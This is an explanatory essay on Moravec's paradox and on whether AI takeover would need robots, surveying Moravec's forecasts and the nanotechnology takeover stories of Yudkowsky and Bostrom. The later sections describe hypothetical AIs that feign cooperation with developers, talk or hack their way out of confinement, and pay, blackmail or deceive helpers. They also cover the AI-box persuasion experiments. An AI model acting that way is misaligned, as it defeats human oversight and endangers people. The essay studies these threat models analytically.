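# Moravec's paradox and the order in which dangerous AI capabilities arrive

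## What Moravec's paradox says and why it matters for AI risk

Moravec's paradox is the observation that tasks people find hard, such as chess, were easier to automate than tasks people find effortless, such as walking or grasping. It is named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, though Marvin Minsky, Rodney Brooks and other artificial intelligence (AI) researchers made much the same observation in the 1980s. In *Mind Children*, Moravec (1988) wrote that it was "comparatively easy to make computers exhibit adult level performance on intelligence tests" or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility.

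Moravec's paradox matters for AI risk because if machines acquire some abilities long before others, dangers that need only the early abilities could arrive long before dangers that need the late ones. The worst outcome under discussion is a takeover, in which AI systems gain irreversible control over human institutions. The paradox seems to bear directly on whether a takeover needs robots, and so on whether slow progress in robotics gives people time, but its implications are less obvious than they look.

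Chess shows the gap well because it includes both kinds of task. Moravec (1991) reported in *The Universal Robot* that Carnegie Mellon had two desk-sized computers that played at grandmaster level, among the hundred best players in the world, when someone typed in the moves. He thought the robotics of the day could produce only a complex and unreliable machine for finding and moving ordinary chess pieces. Choosing a move means searching through positions that the rules define completely, whereas moving a piece requires a camera that can find the board in different lighting, a program that can tell a bishop from a pawn, an arm that can reach over other pieces without toppling them, fingers that grip with the right force, and a way to check that the piece is in the right place.

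In the early 1970s, research groups at MIT and Stanford attached television cameras and robot arms to their computers, and the results shocked the field. Reasoning programs already did their jobs about as well and as fast as college freshmen, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often failed altogether. Moravec ranked their performance far below that of a six-month-old child.

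In *Easy Things Are Hard*, a section of *The Society of Mind*, Minsky (1986) described such a project. He and Seymour Papert wanted a robot that could build with children's blocks. They gave it a camera and a mechanical hand with touch and pressure sensors at the fingertips. Its programs had to find the edges of the blocks and recognise the robot's own hand in the picture. When vision proved unreliable, the team added programs that felt for a block to confirm its position. Other programs made plans, and still others checked that each step had gone as planned. The team even had to work out how to make the robot follow the rule that it must not reuse a block already in the tower, which is so obvious that no adult would think to state it. The work took several years and hundreds of small programs.

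Minsky's conclusion was that "we're least aware of what our minds do best". The remark goes some way to explain why anyone saw a paradox here at all. People judge how complicated a task is by the effort they feel, and they feel the effort of long division but not the effort of picking a spoon out of a drawer. (Moravec's own explanation was evolutionary: natural selection has had far longer to refine seeing and moving than abstract thought.)

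Moravec roughly estimated in 1991 that the average computer was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about level with a person at narrow reasoning such as chess or proving theorems, and a million times less capable at common sense and at perceiving and moving through the real world. The arithmetic gap shows in calculations of pi. William Shanks spent several years in the nineteenth century working out 707 digits by hand and got every digit after the 527th wrong, while a computer on test in 1989 produced more than a billion. The figure for perception, movement and common sense is much less certain than the one for arithmetic, because Moravec extrapolated it from a comparison between the human retina and computer-vision programs.

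The best-known short version comes from the cognitive scientist Steven Pinker, who wrote in *The Language Instinct* (1994) that the lesson of thirty-five years of AI research was that "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard". His easy problems were ones a four-year-old solves: recognising a face, lifting a pencil, walking across a room and answering a question. He concluded that stock analysts, petrochemical engineers and parole board members had reason to worry about their jobs, while gardeners, receptionists and cooks were safe for decades. Answering a question and working as a receptionist fit oddly in these lists, since much of a receptionist's work is talk, whereas a gardener needs a body that can dig.

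### Some terms

Pinker's lists mix sensorimotor and social skills, which need to be kept apart here. Sensorimotor skill is the ability to perceive the surroundings and move accordingly, such as when grasping a cup or walking on rough ground. Social skill is the ability to converse, read other people's beliefs and motives, and influence them. Both feel effortless to most people, and writers still differ over whether the paradox covers both. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) includes socializing and recognizing emotions, along with grasping an object, among the tasks that demand intense computation. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) contrasts only locomotion and chess. The distinction matters greatly for AI risk because a program needs a body to carry a cup but not to hold a conversation.

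A large language model is the kind of program behind ChatGPT. Its developers take a network with a vast number of adjustable values and tune them until the network is good at predicting the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing. They then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. Such a model works on symbols. Many now also accept pictures and sound, but nothing in the basic design involves moving objects.

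An AI agent is a system that pursues a task over many steps. Most current agents are built around a language model. The model proposes an action, such as running a program or opening a web page, and ordinary software carries it out and returns the result. This cycle repeats until the task is finished or somebody stops it. Calling a system an agent does not imply that it has a body or is conscious.

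A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare systems. Moravec used checkers and intelligence tests as informal benchmarks. Building a benchmark from questions a computer can mark takes less work than building one from housework, because someone has to put the kitchen back in order after every attempt.

Finally, reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward. The system tries something, a signal scores the result, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Moravec sketched a version of this for a kitchen robot. At each step of a recipe, the robot's program holds several alternatives, each weighted by how desirable it is. A "pain" program lowers the weights of recent choices after a collision, and a "pleasure" program raises them after a task is done efficiently. A robot that keeps banging its elbow while chopping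 beef with one hand gradually comes to use the other. The example also suggests why the method suits some fields better than others. A chess program can play millions of games against itself, with the rules determining who won, whereas a robot in a physical kitchen needs real time for every attempt. This is partly why Moravec expected later robots to rehearse in simulation.

### Three claims that people run together

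An argument about AI risk that cites Moravec's paradox usually involves three separate claims, and the person making it may defend only one.

One claim is that machines acquire abstract and verbal skills before physical ones. This is a claim about history and forecasting, and it can be right for some skills and wrong for others. Moravec (2000) held a version of it in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, where he wrote that computing might soon automate most of people's informational needs but leave untouched a larger number of essential physical tasks, among them construction, protection, repair, cleaning and transport. His 1988 sentence is narrower, since it contrasts intelligence tests and checkers with perception and mobility and does not mention talk. Adding "verbal" therefore extends the original observation, and much of what follows depends on that extension because skill at checkers poses little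 danger.

Versions of the claim about order differ in strength. Pinker's phrase describes a straight reversal, which would let anyone forecast the next advance in AI by asking what people find difficult. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, makes the weaker claim that difficulty for humans tracks difficulty for AI poorly at best. His example is that people struggle to multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads but can easily draw a box around every cat in a photograph, whereas computers could do the multiplication in the 1950s and did not match people on the photographs until the 2010s. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, compares computing requirements instead of difficulty, and claims that sensorimotor tasks still need more computation than cognitive ones. Those requirements can fall, so this version leaves open how long the order will last. The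 computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, says nobody has ever tested the generalisation in any of these forms.

Another claim is that the skills AI acquired early are enough to create digital danger, meaning harm that an AI can do through text, speech, software and networks, without moving anything itself. The paradox alone does not support this claim. Pocket calculators are far better than people at a skill people find hard, and they threaten no one. Defending the claim requires an account of the world in which the skills are used, for instance that people transfer money on written instructions, that software controls machinery, or that voters and officials act on what they read. It also requires specifying how much danger is meant. It is easy to believe that an AI with no hands could help someone commit fraud, but evidence for that is not automatically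 evidence for the far larger claim that it could bring about a takeover.

The remaining claim is about timing. People disagree about whether the date of an AI catastrophe depends on robots. The robot requirement is the strict form of the view that it does: AI cannot cause a catastrophe until robots can do most physical work. That would take physical competence, the ability of machines to do general physical work without a person's hands. A robot that performs one movement in one factory would not count.

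Accepting one of these claims does not require accepting the others. One person might agree that language came before dexterity but think that chatbots can do only minor damage. Another might agree that AI systems could wreck computer networks next year but hold that permanent control over humanity must wait for machines that can repair power lines, because an AI that cannot maintain its own electricity supply could not keep control for long. A third might reject the order and still be alarmed, expecting robots to improve so quickly that it stops mattering which skill came first.

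Bara's paper takes an economic model of a world with artificial general intelligence (AI that can do the full range of human work) and divides its tasks into cognitive and physical ones. Without the division, workers' share of all income falls towards zero. With it, the share settles at a constant above zero, assuming that some physical tasks are bottlenecks, that computing power is finite, and that automating those tasks takes an enormous or even infinite amount of computing. People keep earning because the economy still needs them for some tasks. This result depends on the bottleneck assumption and concerns only wages. Concluding that people would also stay in charge requires another argument, because workers can be indispensable without having any say in decisions.

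### One observation, two conclusions

Someone who watches a robot fail to fold a shirt, which children learn to do at home, might conclude that dangerous AI is as far off as capable robots. On this view, running the world's farms, ports, hospitals and armies is largely physical work, so an AI that can't do that work can't do much harm, even if it means to. The historian Yuval Noah Harari discussed the core of this reasoning in an April 2023 talk, *AI and the Future of Humanity*. He took up the idea that AI must reach two milestones before it can threaten people: becoming conscious, and getting around houses, cities, mountains and forests at least as dexterously as humans do. He asked how AI systems could take over the physical world if they cannot move around it. He granted that AI seemed far from both milestones, and mentioned that the date at which self-driving vehicles would dominate the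 roads kept receding.

Harari raised the argument to reject it, saying that an AI needs neither consciousness nor the ability to move to threaten the survival of human civilisation. In an essay for *The Economist*, he wrote that the threat lay in language. Earlier fears had concerned machines that would kill, enslave or replace people by physical means, whereas the new systems had gained a remarkable ability to manipulate and generate words, sounds and images, and so had "hacked the operating system of our civilisation". On this view, a robot's failure with a shirt is irrelevant, or even a bad sign, because it invites people to relax when the skills that matter are already here. On Harari's account, AI first gained the ability to influence people through what they read and hear, and people can already do the physical work.

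Both reasoners accept the same fact about robots but disagree about the claim of sufficiency. The argument of the person with the shirt works only if the robot requirement is true or nearly true. A more cautious version of the reassurance allows for digital danger but holds that physical dangers will come with warning, because robotics is hard and will not improve overnight. Narayanan reports hearing this often and calls it false comfort, because he thinks a breakthrough in robotics could come at any time. He also disagrees with the alarmed side, since he thinks talk of imminent superhuman reasoning rests on the same paradox and is just as poorly founded.

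A related dispute is whether intelligence is possible without a body. If thinking depended on physical experience, slow progress in robotics would also slow progress in thinking, which would be another reason for reassurance. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* argues that a system can be intelligent without any intuition for the physical world, and that it could in theory acquire such intuition without a body, although a body would make the learning much easier. If these arguments are right, they remove one reason to think that a bodiless intelligence could do no harm, though they don't establish how much harm it could do.

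Much of the disagreement over whether the paradox is reassuring or alarming concerns the people who still do the physical work. Moravec expected construction, repair and transport to "remain in human hands" for some time after computers had taken over the handling of information. Those who find the paradox reassuring see these workers, such as the electricians who keep a data centre running, as a safeguard, since an AI would depend on people who could refuse. Those who find it alarming worry that the same workers might carry out physical steps for an AI because they are paid, deceived, coerced or sympathetic.

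## 1976 to 1998: Moravec's predicted order, with social skill near the end

Moravec explained his paradox by the age of the skills involved. Animals have competed for hundreds of millions of years to find food and escape danger, and natural selection kept the ones that saw and moved well. Over that time, large parts of the brain became efficiently organised for seeing and moving. People rarely notice how good they are at this, because everyone else and most animals can do it too. In *Mind Children*, Moravec called abstract thought a new trick, perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and described deliberate reasoning as a thin veneer over a far older, mostly unconscious sensorimotor skill. Natural selection has had little time to improve reasoning, so people do it slowly and badly, and a machine can match them without being very good at it. Matching them at catching a ball is much harder, because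 that relies on the older skills. According to this evolutionary-age argument, the longer natural selection has refined a skill, the harder it is to build into a machine.

Arithmetic shows how inefficient the new trick is. In *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec (2000) wrote that a person doing a sum uses tens of billions of neurons to process about one digit a second, whereas a brain rewired as ten billion arithmetic circuits would outperform the first computers a millionfold. He compared calculation to small ripples on a deep, turbulent pool. People can make the ripples only by calming the pool through intense concentration, but ripples are much easier to make in a shallow pan, such as an abacus.

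Moravec fitted this explanation to an observation he already had. Some twenty years after the robot arms at MIT and Stanford had struggled to handle blocks, he wrote that the greater difficulty of perceiving and acting was "not hard to rationalize in evolutionary terms". An explanation made after the fact can still be right, but this one has a weak step. A machine can match people with little computation at something they do badly, yet the task itself may still be hard. People are bad at forecasting the weather a month ahead, and so are computers. Machines can also surpass animals at old skills. Birds had been flying for more than a hundred million years when engineers began building aircraft, and within a few decades aircraft were far faster than any bird.

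### How much computing a brain needs

*The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (Moravec, 1976) compares AI research to flight. Getting off the ground with a weak engine is heartbreakingly difficult, Moravec wrote, but "with enough power anything will fly". He thought AI researchers were trying to fly with steam engines, and he supported this by comparing the human visual system with the PDP-10, the usual computer in AI laboratories. By his estimate, the visual system carries out about 10 billion simple operations a second on the points of an image. The PDP-10 needed 160 seconds to perform one such operation across a million-point image, which made it 1.6 million times too slow. A separate calculation, based on the number of neurons and how often they can fire, also gave a factor of about a million. He expected the price of computing to fall a thousandfold in ten years. He thought a million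 dollars would therefore buy the equivalent of a human brain by about 1986, but it did not.

John McCarthy, who had founded the Stanford laboratory where Moravec worked, replied in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He doubted that current ideas would necessarily produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times more processing power, and he suspected that existing computers could get there if someone programmed them well enough. He noted that, on Moravec's figures, a newer model of the PDP-10 should be able to process one large image completely in 32,000 seconds, or about nine hours. If vision lacked only speed, he argued, somebody ought to be able to demonstrate it working slowly. This is a good objection. The best answer to it in Moravec's essay is that researchers need speed to find the right program, because they have to try many schemes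 and compare the results, which is impractical at nine hours an image.

By 1998 Moravec had moved his date for humanlike machines several times. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* (Moravec, 1998), he recalled arguing in 1978 that a crash program costing billions of dollars might produce one in as little as ten years. In 1988 he expected $10,000 personal computers to be capable of this in forty years. In 1998 he expected the same of $1,000 computers, again in forty years.

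Moravec blamed part of the delay on budgets. In *Power and Presence* (1998), he reported that the power available to a typical AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS (a million instructions per second) from 1960 to 1990, because laboratories moved to cheaper machines as fast as computing got cheaper. They went from ten-million-dollar supercomputers in the mid-1960s to ten-thousand-dollar workstations in the late 1980s. This explains much of the paradox those researchers encountered, because 1 MIPS was far more than a person can manage at arithmetic but only a thousandth of the power Moravec thought it took to imitate a retina.

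Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, based his estimate of the brain's computing power on the retina, because biologists understood it well and engineers had written programs that do a similar job. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina. Each signals edges or movement at one spot in the image, and the retina handles about ten images a second. A robot-vision program needs about 100 instructions for each such detection, so matching the retina takes about a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it should take about 100 million MIPS. Moravec expected home computers to have that much power before 2030.

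In 1991 Moravec estimated the brain's computing power at ten trillion operations a second, or 10 million MIPS, a tenth of his 1998 estimate. His estimate for the retina was the same both times, so in effect he had counted the brain as 10,000 retinas in 1991 and as 100,000 in 1998.

Moravec used chess to support his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions to examine one, so Deep Blue was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS at chess, a thirtieth of the estimate for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to the game, but nobody had measured this. Under the 1991 estimate, the fraction would be about a third, and the match is not evidence for one estimate over the other.

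*Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), published in the same journal as the paper, contains objections and Moravec's replies. Anders Sandberg, a neural-network researcher, doubted that the retina is typical of nervous tissue, since it is flat and highly specialised while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network. He thought the estimate might be ten to a hundred times too low. His calculation from the signals passing between groups of cells in the cortex gave a figure a hundred times higher than Moravec's. But he also counted neurons and found the brain only 1,000 to 10,000 times larger than the retina, which would reduce Moravec's figure. Moravec preferred volume to neuron counts, because evolution can make one large neuron as easily as two small ones, and he conceded that using the retina might make his estimate too high or too low. Computing power was then doubling about every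 year, so a hundredfold error would shift the predicted date by only about seven years.

The hardware forecast has nearly come true. In 2025, Nvidia's fastest graphics card for home computers could do about 100 trillion simple arithmetic operations a second, roughly 100 million MIPS, and sold for about $2,000. This comparison is generous to the forecast, because a graphics card reaches that speed only when it does the same thing to many numbers at once, and Moravec had general-purpose computers in mind. Dan Clemmensen, a systems architect, had questioned Moravec's focus on general-purpose computers in the commentary. Moravec agreed that graphics hardware was a good example of useful specialisation but thought its advantage might be fleeting. The advantage has lasted, and most of today's AI runs on descendants of that hardware.

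Robin Hanson, an economist, asked what the extra power would buy. Moravec's evidence came from chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition, where programs had improved as computers got faster. Hanson pointed out that many AI researchers had avoided exactly those fields because they thought computing power was the limit there. They had gone into fields where they thought the limit was how much a program knew, and faster computers need not help with that. Moravec replied that most human know-how is unconscious and takes both enormous computing power and enormous stores of accumulated knowledge, which concedes a good deal. (Language models have since blurred the distinction, because their developers use computing power to extract knowledge from text.)

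Hanson also wondered whether Moravec would fire most AI researchers and give the rest supercomputers. Moravec estimated that 1,000 researchers on ordinary workstations would reach full AI in year 20, while 125 researchers with eight times the computing power each could reach it in year 17, and ten researchers with a supercomputer each could reach it in year 14. But he did not believe that ten people could do enough trial and error in that time. He therefore thought that computing power determined the pace of progress as long as plenty of people were using it to experiment.

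Moravec had also assumed that nobody would use a twenty-million-dollar machine to imitate one person when millions of people were available cheaply. David Villa thought it would be worth the money, either to prove it could be done or because slightly more money might buy something smarter than a person. AI companies have since spent far more than twenty million dollars.

In *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* (2026), the essayist Gwern Branwen refers to Moravec's "vindication." The word is fair for Moravec's view that computing power is important, but his forecasts about which abilities would come first have done much worse.

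### A robot generation for each decade

In 1991 Moravec expected universal (general-purpose) robots to go through four generations of about ten years each. He based the schedule on matching animal brains to the rising power of computers, and in 2000 he gave each generation a computing speed in MIPS (millions of instructions per second).

| Generation | Dates (1991) | Power (2000) | Animal | What is new |
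|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dumb | 2000–2010 | 5,000 MIPS | Lizard | Follows fixed programs for chores such as cleaning and fetching |
| Learning | 2010–2020 | 100,000 MIPS | Mouse | Changes its choices after success or failure |
| Imagery | 2020–2030 | 5 million MIPS | Monkey | Rehearses tasks in a simulation of its surroundings |
| Reasoning | 2030–2040 | 100 million MIPS | Human | Abstracts and generalises |

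Robot vacuum cleaners reached homes before 2005, as Moravec had predicted in 1998, but the robot he expected by 2010, able to do almost any simple chore, did not appear. Learning from reward had its famous successes of the 2010s in games such as Go, while his imagined kitchen robot, which would learn to chop with its other hand, did not exist. Robot developers in the 2020s do rehearse tasks in simulation, as he predicted, but in 2026 they are still working on the general-purpose machine. Reasoning came early, in programs with no body. Robots have progressed more in getting around than in handling objects. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several American cities, though the roboticist Rodney Brooks did not expect Waymo, which runs some of them, to reach fifty US cities in 2027.

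The evolutionary-age argument gives a reason to expect delays early in this schedule. By Moravec's count, it took 300 million years to get from ancestors with insect-sized brains to something like a lizard, another 150 million to reach a mouse, 70 million more to reach a monkey and 50 million more to reach a human. If age measures difficulty, reaching the lizard stage was more than half the work, yet he gave it the same ten years as each later stage. He saw the mismatch, and wrote in the 1998 preface that his time scale was probably "too bold in the short run and too timid in the long run".

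On this schedule, reasoning programs improve alongside the robots, and Moravec expected them to be quite superhuman by the 2030s. But they work from small amounts of clean information that people have prepared, while a camera produces large amounts of noisy data. The third-generation robot's simulator would turn that data into usable facts, such as the presence of a knife on the countertop. Once engineers joined a reasoning program to such a simulator, the machine would have most human abilities. After that, from about 2050, Moravec thought machines could finally replace people in every essential task, including management and research as well as manual work.

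Moravec expected robots to replace people by working better and more cheaply. He rather looked forward to this, and thought of the robots as humanity's children. Someone defending the robot requirement can fairly cite him for the view that an economy needs people until machines have capable bodies. But in these papers he did not address whether a reasoning program without a body could do serious harm before then.

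### The landscape and the flood

The 1998 paper also contains Moravec's best-known picture of the order. He asked readers to imagine a "landscape of human competence", with arithmetic and rote memorisation in the lowlands, theorem proving and chess in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the mountain peaks. Height represents how good people are at a task and, by the evolutionary-age argument, how hard Moravec thought it was for computers. Improving computers are a flood that had covered the lowlands about fifty years earlier, replacing human calculators and record clerks, and had reached the foothills by 1998. He thought that at that rate the peaks would be submerged within another half century, by about 2048.

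Computers had reached human level at chess just before Moravec wrote, and they have since largely done so at theorem proving. Locomotion and hand-eye coordination are still mostly beyond them in 2026. Moravec clearly placed social interaction too late in the order, since language models could hold a conversation and argue persuasively before robots could reliably clear a table.

Moravec put social skill late in the order because he expected machines to learn about people by working among them. In his 2000 account, robots start to model people's goals, beliefs, feelings and preferences only in the third generation, after they can already move around and handle objects. He thought building those models would take thousands of programmers and a population of robots gathering experience. He did not foresee that developers would get much of the same knowledge from text people had already written.

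The evolutionary-age argument doesn't clearly put social skill on a peak, because "social interaction" includes both old and new skills. Apes were reading one another's intentions long before anyone spoke a sentence, so reading a face counts as an old skill, but language is unique to people and recent by evolutionary standards. Moravec's flood also assumes that the water rises to the same level everywhere. He wrote that the potential of computers extends uniformly over all tasks, so on his map only the height of a task determines when computers master it. Hanson's distinction between fields short of computing and fields short of knowledge was a reason to doubt this, because knowledge may be plentiful for one task and scarce for another.

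Moravec's error about social skill matters more for judging danger than the delay in robotics does. On his map, machines that can persuade people arrive at about the same time as machines that can walk and grasp, so anyone who trusted it could have taken clumsy robots as a sign that manipulative software was also far off.

Moravec's explanation of why he expected the robot industry to drive progress in AI weakens that comfort. Replying to Hanson, he wrote that ordinary computers, unlike robots, have the "option of relying on human intelligence to avoid the hard parts" of a problem, such as getting data from the physical world or acting on it. In 2000 he gave the example of a medical diagnosis program, which needs a practitioner to enter the symptoms and carry out the treatment. He meant this as a limitation of such programs, but it also means that a program without hands can get physical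 things done whenever a person is willing to do them.

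## 1986 to 2022: Takeover stories that depended on nanotechnology

A medical diagnosis program can rely on a practitioner because the practitioner wants the patient treated. An AI attempting a takeover would be relying on the people it was trying to overpower, who make its chips, supply its electricity, and could stop cooperating once they noticed. In the best-known early stories of AI takeover, the AI therefore gets its own machinery. That machinery comes from molecular nanotechnology, the proposal to build machines and materials atom by atom, and not from the kind of robots Moravec was working on.

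### Drexler's assemblers

The engineer Eric Drexler presented the proposal to general readers in *Engines of Creation* (1986). Living cells already contain molecular machines, such as the ribosome, which reads genetic instructions and links amino acids into a protein in the order they specify. Drexler argued that engineers could learn to design proteins as simple machine parts, use those parts to make sturdier machines out of other materials, and eventually make what he called assemblers. These would hold reactive molecules in exactly the right position to bond, whereas ordinary chemistry mixes vast numbers of molecules and lets them collide at random.

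An assembler that can make almost anything can make another assembler, so their number could grow exponentially. A machine the size of a bacterium weighs about a trillionth of a gram, and sixty doublings would produce about a tonne of them. Drexler warned that self-replicating artificial microbes tougher than real ones might spread on the wind and destroy all life on the planet within days.

Assemblers would also avoid the difficulty behind Moravec's paradox, since they would handle identical parts in positions their designers had chosen, not varied objects in unpredictable places. If that is right, making an assembler is mainly a problem of design and calculation, and a program that excelled at both might gain control of matter without learning to handle everyday objects.

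### Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's stories

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made assemblers part of a takeover story in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (Yudkowsky 2006), a chapter that Oxford University Press published in 2008. He was answering the objection that a fast mind is no great threat because it can operate machinery only as fast as people carry out its orders. He asked readers to imagine a civilisation locked in a box, able to affect the outside world only through mechanical arms that moved a few thousandths of a millimetre a second. He argued that its members would put all their ingenuity into finding the shortest route to faster arms.

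A fast AI might find human helpers very slow. Signals in the brain travel at about half a millionth of the speed of light, and Yudkowsky argued that physics permits a mind a million times faster than a human one, which would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds. In his example, such an AI works out how to design proteins that perform chosen functions. It orders what it needs by email from commercial laboratories, then gets somebody to combine what arrives by paying, blackmailing or deceiving them. The result is a crude molecular machine, which makes better ones, and so on up to machines that copy themselves. Yudkowsky guessed that this might take about a week after the AI solved the protein problem, which for the AI would be 19,500 years of thinking.

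Yudkowsky presented this route as one he had thought of, and supposed that the AI would find a better one. He compared the task to breaking into a computer by combining several minor security flaws and trying another way whenever one is blocked. In his story, an AI with fast machinery would have no use for robot armies, blackmail or economic pressure. It could kill people without hating them, because it could use their atoms for something else. In the same part of the chapter, he warned that each added detail makes a story less probable, even though people often find the detailed version more believable. He acknowledged that this applied to his own story too.

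The philosopher Nick Bostrom divided an AI takeover into stages in *Superintelligence* (2014). His AI first learns to improve itself and becomes far more capable than any person. It then prepares in secret, cooperating so that its developers suspect nothing. If they have cut it off from the internet, it talks or hacks its way out. Once it is strong enough to drop the secrecy, it strikes, perhaps with a self-copying weapon that it has already spread thinly around the world. Bostrom wrote that a superintelligence might instead hijack political processes, manipulate financial markets, distort the flow of information or hack into existing weapons, without inventing new ones. But he suspected that these routes would be needlessly slow compared with machinery that works at molecular speed.

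Yudkowsky's most discussed version appears in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons for expecting advanced AI to kill everyone. He claims that a sufficiently capable AI with a reasonable connection to the outside world would have little trouble becoming overwhelmingly powerful without human infrastructure. As before, the AI uses mail-order laboratories and an unwitting helper, but the final product is now "diamondoid bacteria", self-copying machines that live on sunlight and air, drift around the planet, enter people's bloodstreams and kill everyone at the same moment. Yudkowsky calls the scenario a lower bound because he thinks known physics allows it and a real superintelligence would do at least as well.

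One step in the story has become easier since 2006. Sceptics used to ask how even a superintelligence could predict the shapes of folded proteins. Yudkowsky writes in *AGI Ruin* that he hears this less often since AlphaFold 2, a program from the AI company DeepMind, largely managed it in 2020. But the AI in the story must also design proteins that do things no known protein does, and it must succeed in very few attempts. Yudkowsky noted that some laboratories boasted of delivery in 72 hours, so the week in his story leaves time for about two orders.

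### Persuasion and hacking in the early stories

Yudkowsky had tested persuasion before he wrote the chapter. Some people proposed keeping an AI in sealed hardware with a single text channel to its programmers, and he replied that a superhuman AI would talk a programmer into letting it out. To test this, Yudkowsky (2002) played the AI in private online chats with a "gatekeeper" who could not imagine being persuaded. The gatekeeper had to keep talking for at least two hours but could refuse to release the AI for any reason or none. If the AI was not released, the gatekeeper collected $10 in the first test and $20 in the second.

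Both gatekeepers, Nathan Russell in March 2002 and David McFadzean in July, let Yudkowsky out. McFadzean held out for about four hours, by Yudkowsky's estimate. Yudkowsky has kept the conversations secret because, as he explained in an email at the time, he did not want people to read a transcript and decide that they would have resisted. Nobody can therefore check what persuaded the gatekeepers, and he called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". In *Shut up and do the impossible* (2008), he reported three more games for larger sums, of which he won one and lost two. Three wins out of five is still surprising for a person using only text, but it is weak evidence about a real laboratory. The players knew that nothing would escape, and the rules allowed only one gatekeeper, who could not consult anybody.

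In Yudkowsky's AI-box experiment, the person playing the AI did not win by getting the gatekeeper to accept a complicated blueprint for a nanomanufacturing device, though a real AI could obviously use one to escape. Yudkowsky wanted to know whether the gatekeeper would freely decide to release the AI. A real AI would have an easier task, since any trick would do, and he pointed out that where security was lax it might only have to persuade a night janitor with a phone.

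In the 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky complained that the word "intelligence" makes people picture "book-smarts-in-a-box", an AI good at chess and mathematics but not at persuading people or manipulating social situations. Moravec's landscape put social interaction on the peaks beside locomotion, but Yudkowsky treated social skill as another form of thinking, so a machine that could out-think people in general would also surpass them socially. He was closer to the truth than Moravec about whether a program needs a body before it can learn social skills. But he had in mind a machine that surpassed people at nearly everything, and language models learned to converse without reaching that level.

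Bostrom made hacking one of six "superpowers" that an AI might have, although it appears in the chapter mainly as a comparison. The others were strategy, social manipulation, technology research, making money and improving its own intelligence. He expected an AI with the hacking superpower to steal computing power and funds, escape confinement and seize infrastructure or military robots. Social manipulation would let it recruit human supporters, win over its gatekeepers and influence governments.

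Takeover stories written after 2019 put more emphasis on hacking, persuasion and human helpers, but the older stories already included all three. The more substantial change was in how long the AI depends on people. Yudkowsky's AI needs one deceived person for a short job, after which its own machines take over. Without nanotechnology, an AI has to keep a great many people working for it, or at least not working against it, for months or years, and it has to use persuasion and hacking for most of the takeover instead of just the start. Such an AI could also be much less capable, because it doesn't have to invent nanotechnology in a week.

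### Smalley's objections

The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley thought assemblers were impossible. In a 2001 article in *Scientific American*, he argued that controlling a reaction atom by atom would require many tiny "magic fingers". Because the fingers would themselves be made of atoms, he wrote, they would not fit into the available space, and the atoms they carried would stick to them. Drexler replied in an open letter in April 2003. According to the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, he pointed out that none of his proposals had involved such fingers. His assemblers would hold reactive molecules in position and leave the bonding to ordinary chemical forces.

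*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced the last round of their debate in *Chemical & Engineering News*. Smalley now accepted that something like an enzyme or a ribosome could do precise chemistry, but objected that enzymes work in water and that a machine dependent on water could not make steel or silicon crystals. Drexler answered that his machines would work dry, with moving parts bringing molecules together like conveyors in a factory.

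The Foresight Institute treated Smalley's point about enzymes as a concession. The New Atlantis (2004), a magazine friendly to Drexler, claimed that nobody had sustained a scientific case against him in the dozen years since he set out his ideas in detail. That is a reasonable answer to the charge that assemblers are impossible, but it leaves open whether anyone can build one. Neither Drexler nor Smalley could point to an experiment in which a machine of the kind Drexler proposed had worked, or had failed for a reason that would apply to all such machines.

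### What happened when people tried

A computational physicist who writes as titotal later looked for the experiments behind these stories in *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023). He or she traced the phrase "diamondoid bacteria" to a September 2021 tweet by Yudkowsky and found no earlier use. The nearest real research was the Nanofactory Collaboration, a project that Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle led from the early 2000s. They hoped to have large-scale programmable assembly by 2023 and commercial nanofactories by 2030. As far as titotal could tell, every publication the project listed was theory or simulation.

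A typical paper simulated a tool for putting two carbon atoms onto a diamond surface. A bricklayer can grip a brick and let go, but that kind of friction doesn't exist between single atoms, so the tool has to bond to its load and then break the bond. titotal compares this to gluing your hand to a brick, gluing the brick to the wall and ripping your hand away. The brick may come away with the hand. In the simulation, a tool with a germanium tip failed to leave the atoms behind in four attempts out of five, and one with a silicon tip failed every time, which gave some support to Smalley's worry about sticky fingers. A later paper claimed that the germanium tool always worked, but titotal doubted it, since the atoms would have to end up in the higher-energy state every time. The first paper also found that two tools could fuse if they touched, which would make it hard to run many side by side.

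Only one group, led by the University of Nottingham physicist Philip Moriarty, tried the physical experiments. Moriarty had joined the project after publicly criticising it. He told titotal that his group spent ten months on diamond and got only a few blurred images of the surface before switching to silicon. Part of the problem was repairing the probe's tip. On silicon, researchers can restore a damaged tip with a pulse of voltage or by pressing it into the surface. Diamond is too hard for that, so they had to move the tip to a piece of metal, repair it there and bring it back. With silicon, the group built a tiny switch that a probe could flip by mechanical force. But Moriarty said that 33 years after IBM researchers spelled out the company's name in xenon atoms, nobody had used such probes to assemble even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure.

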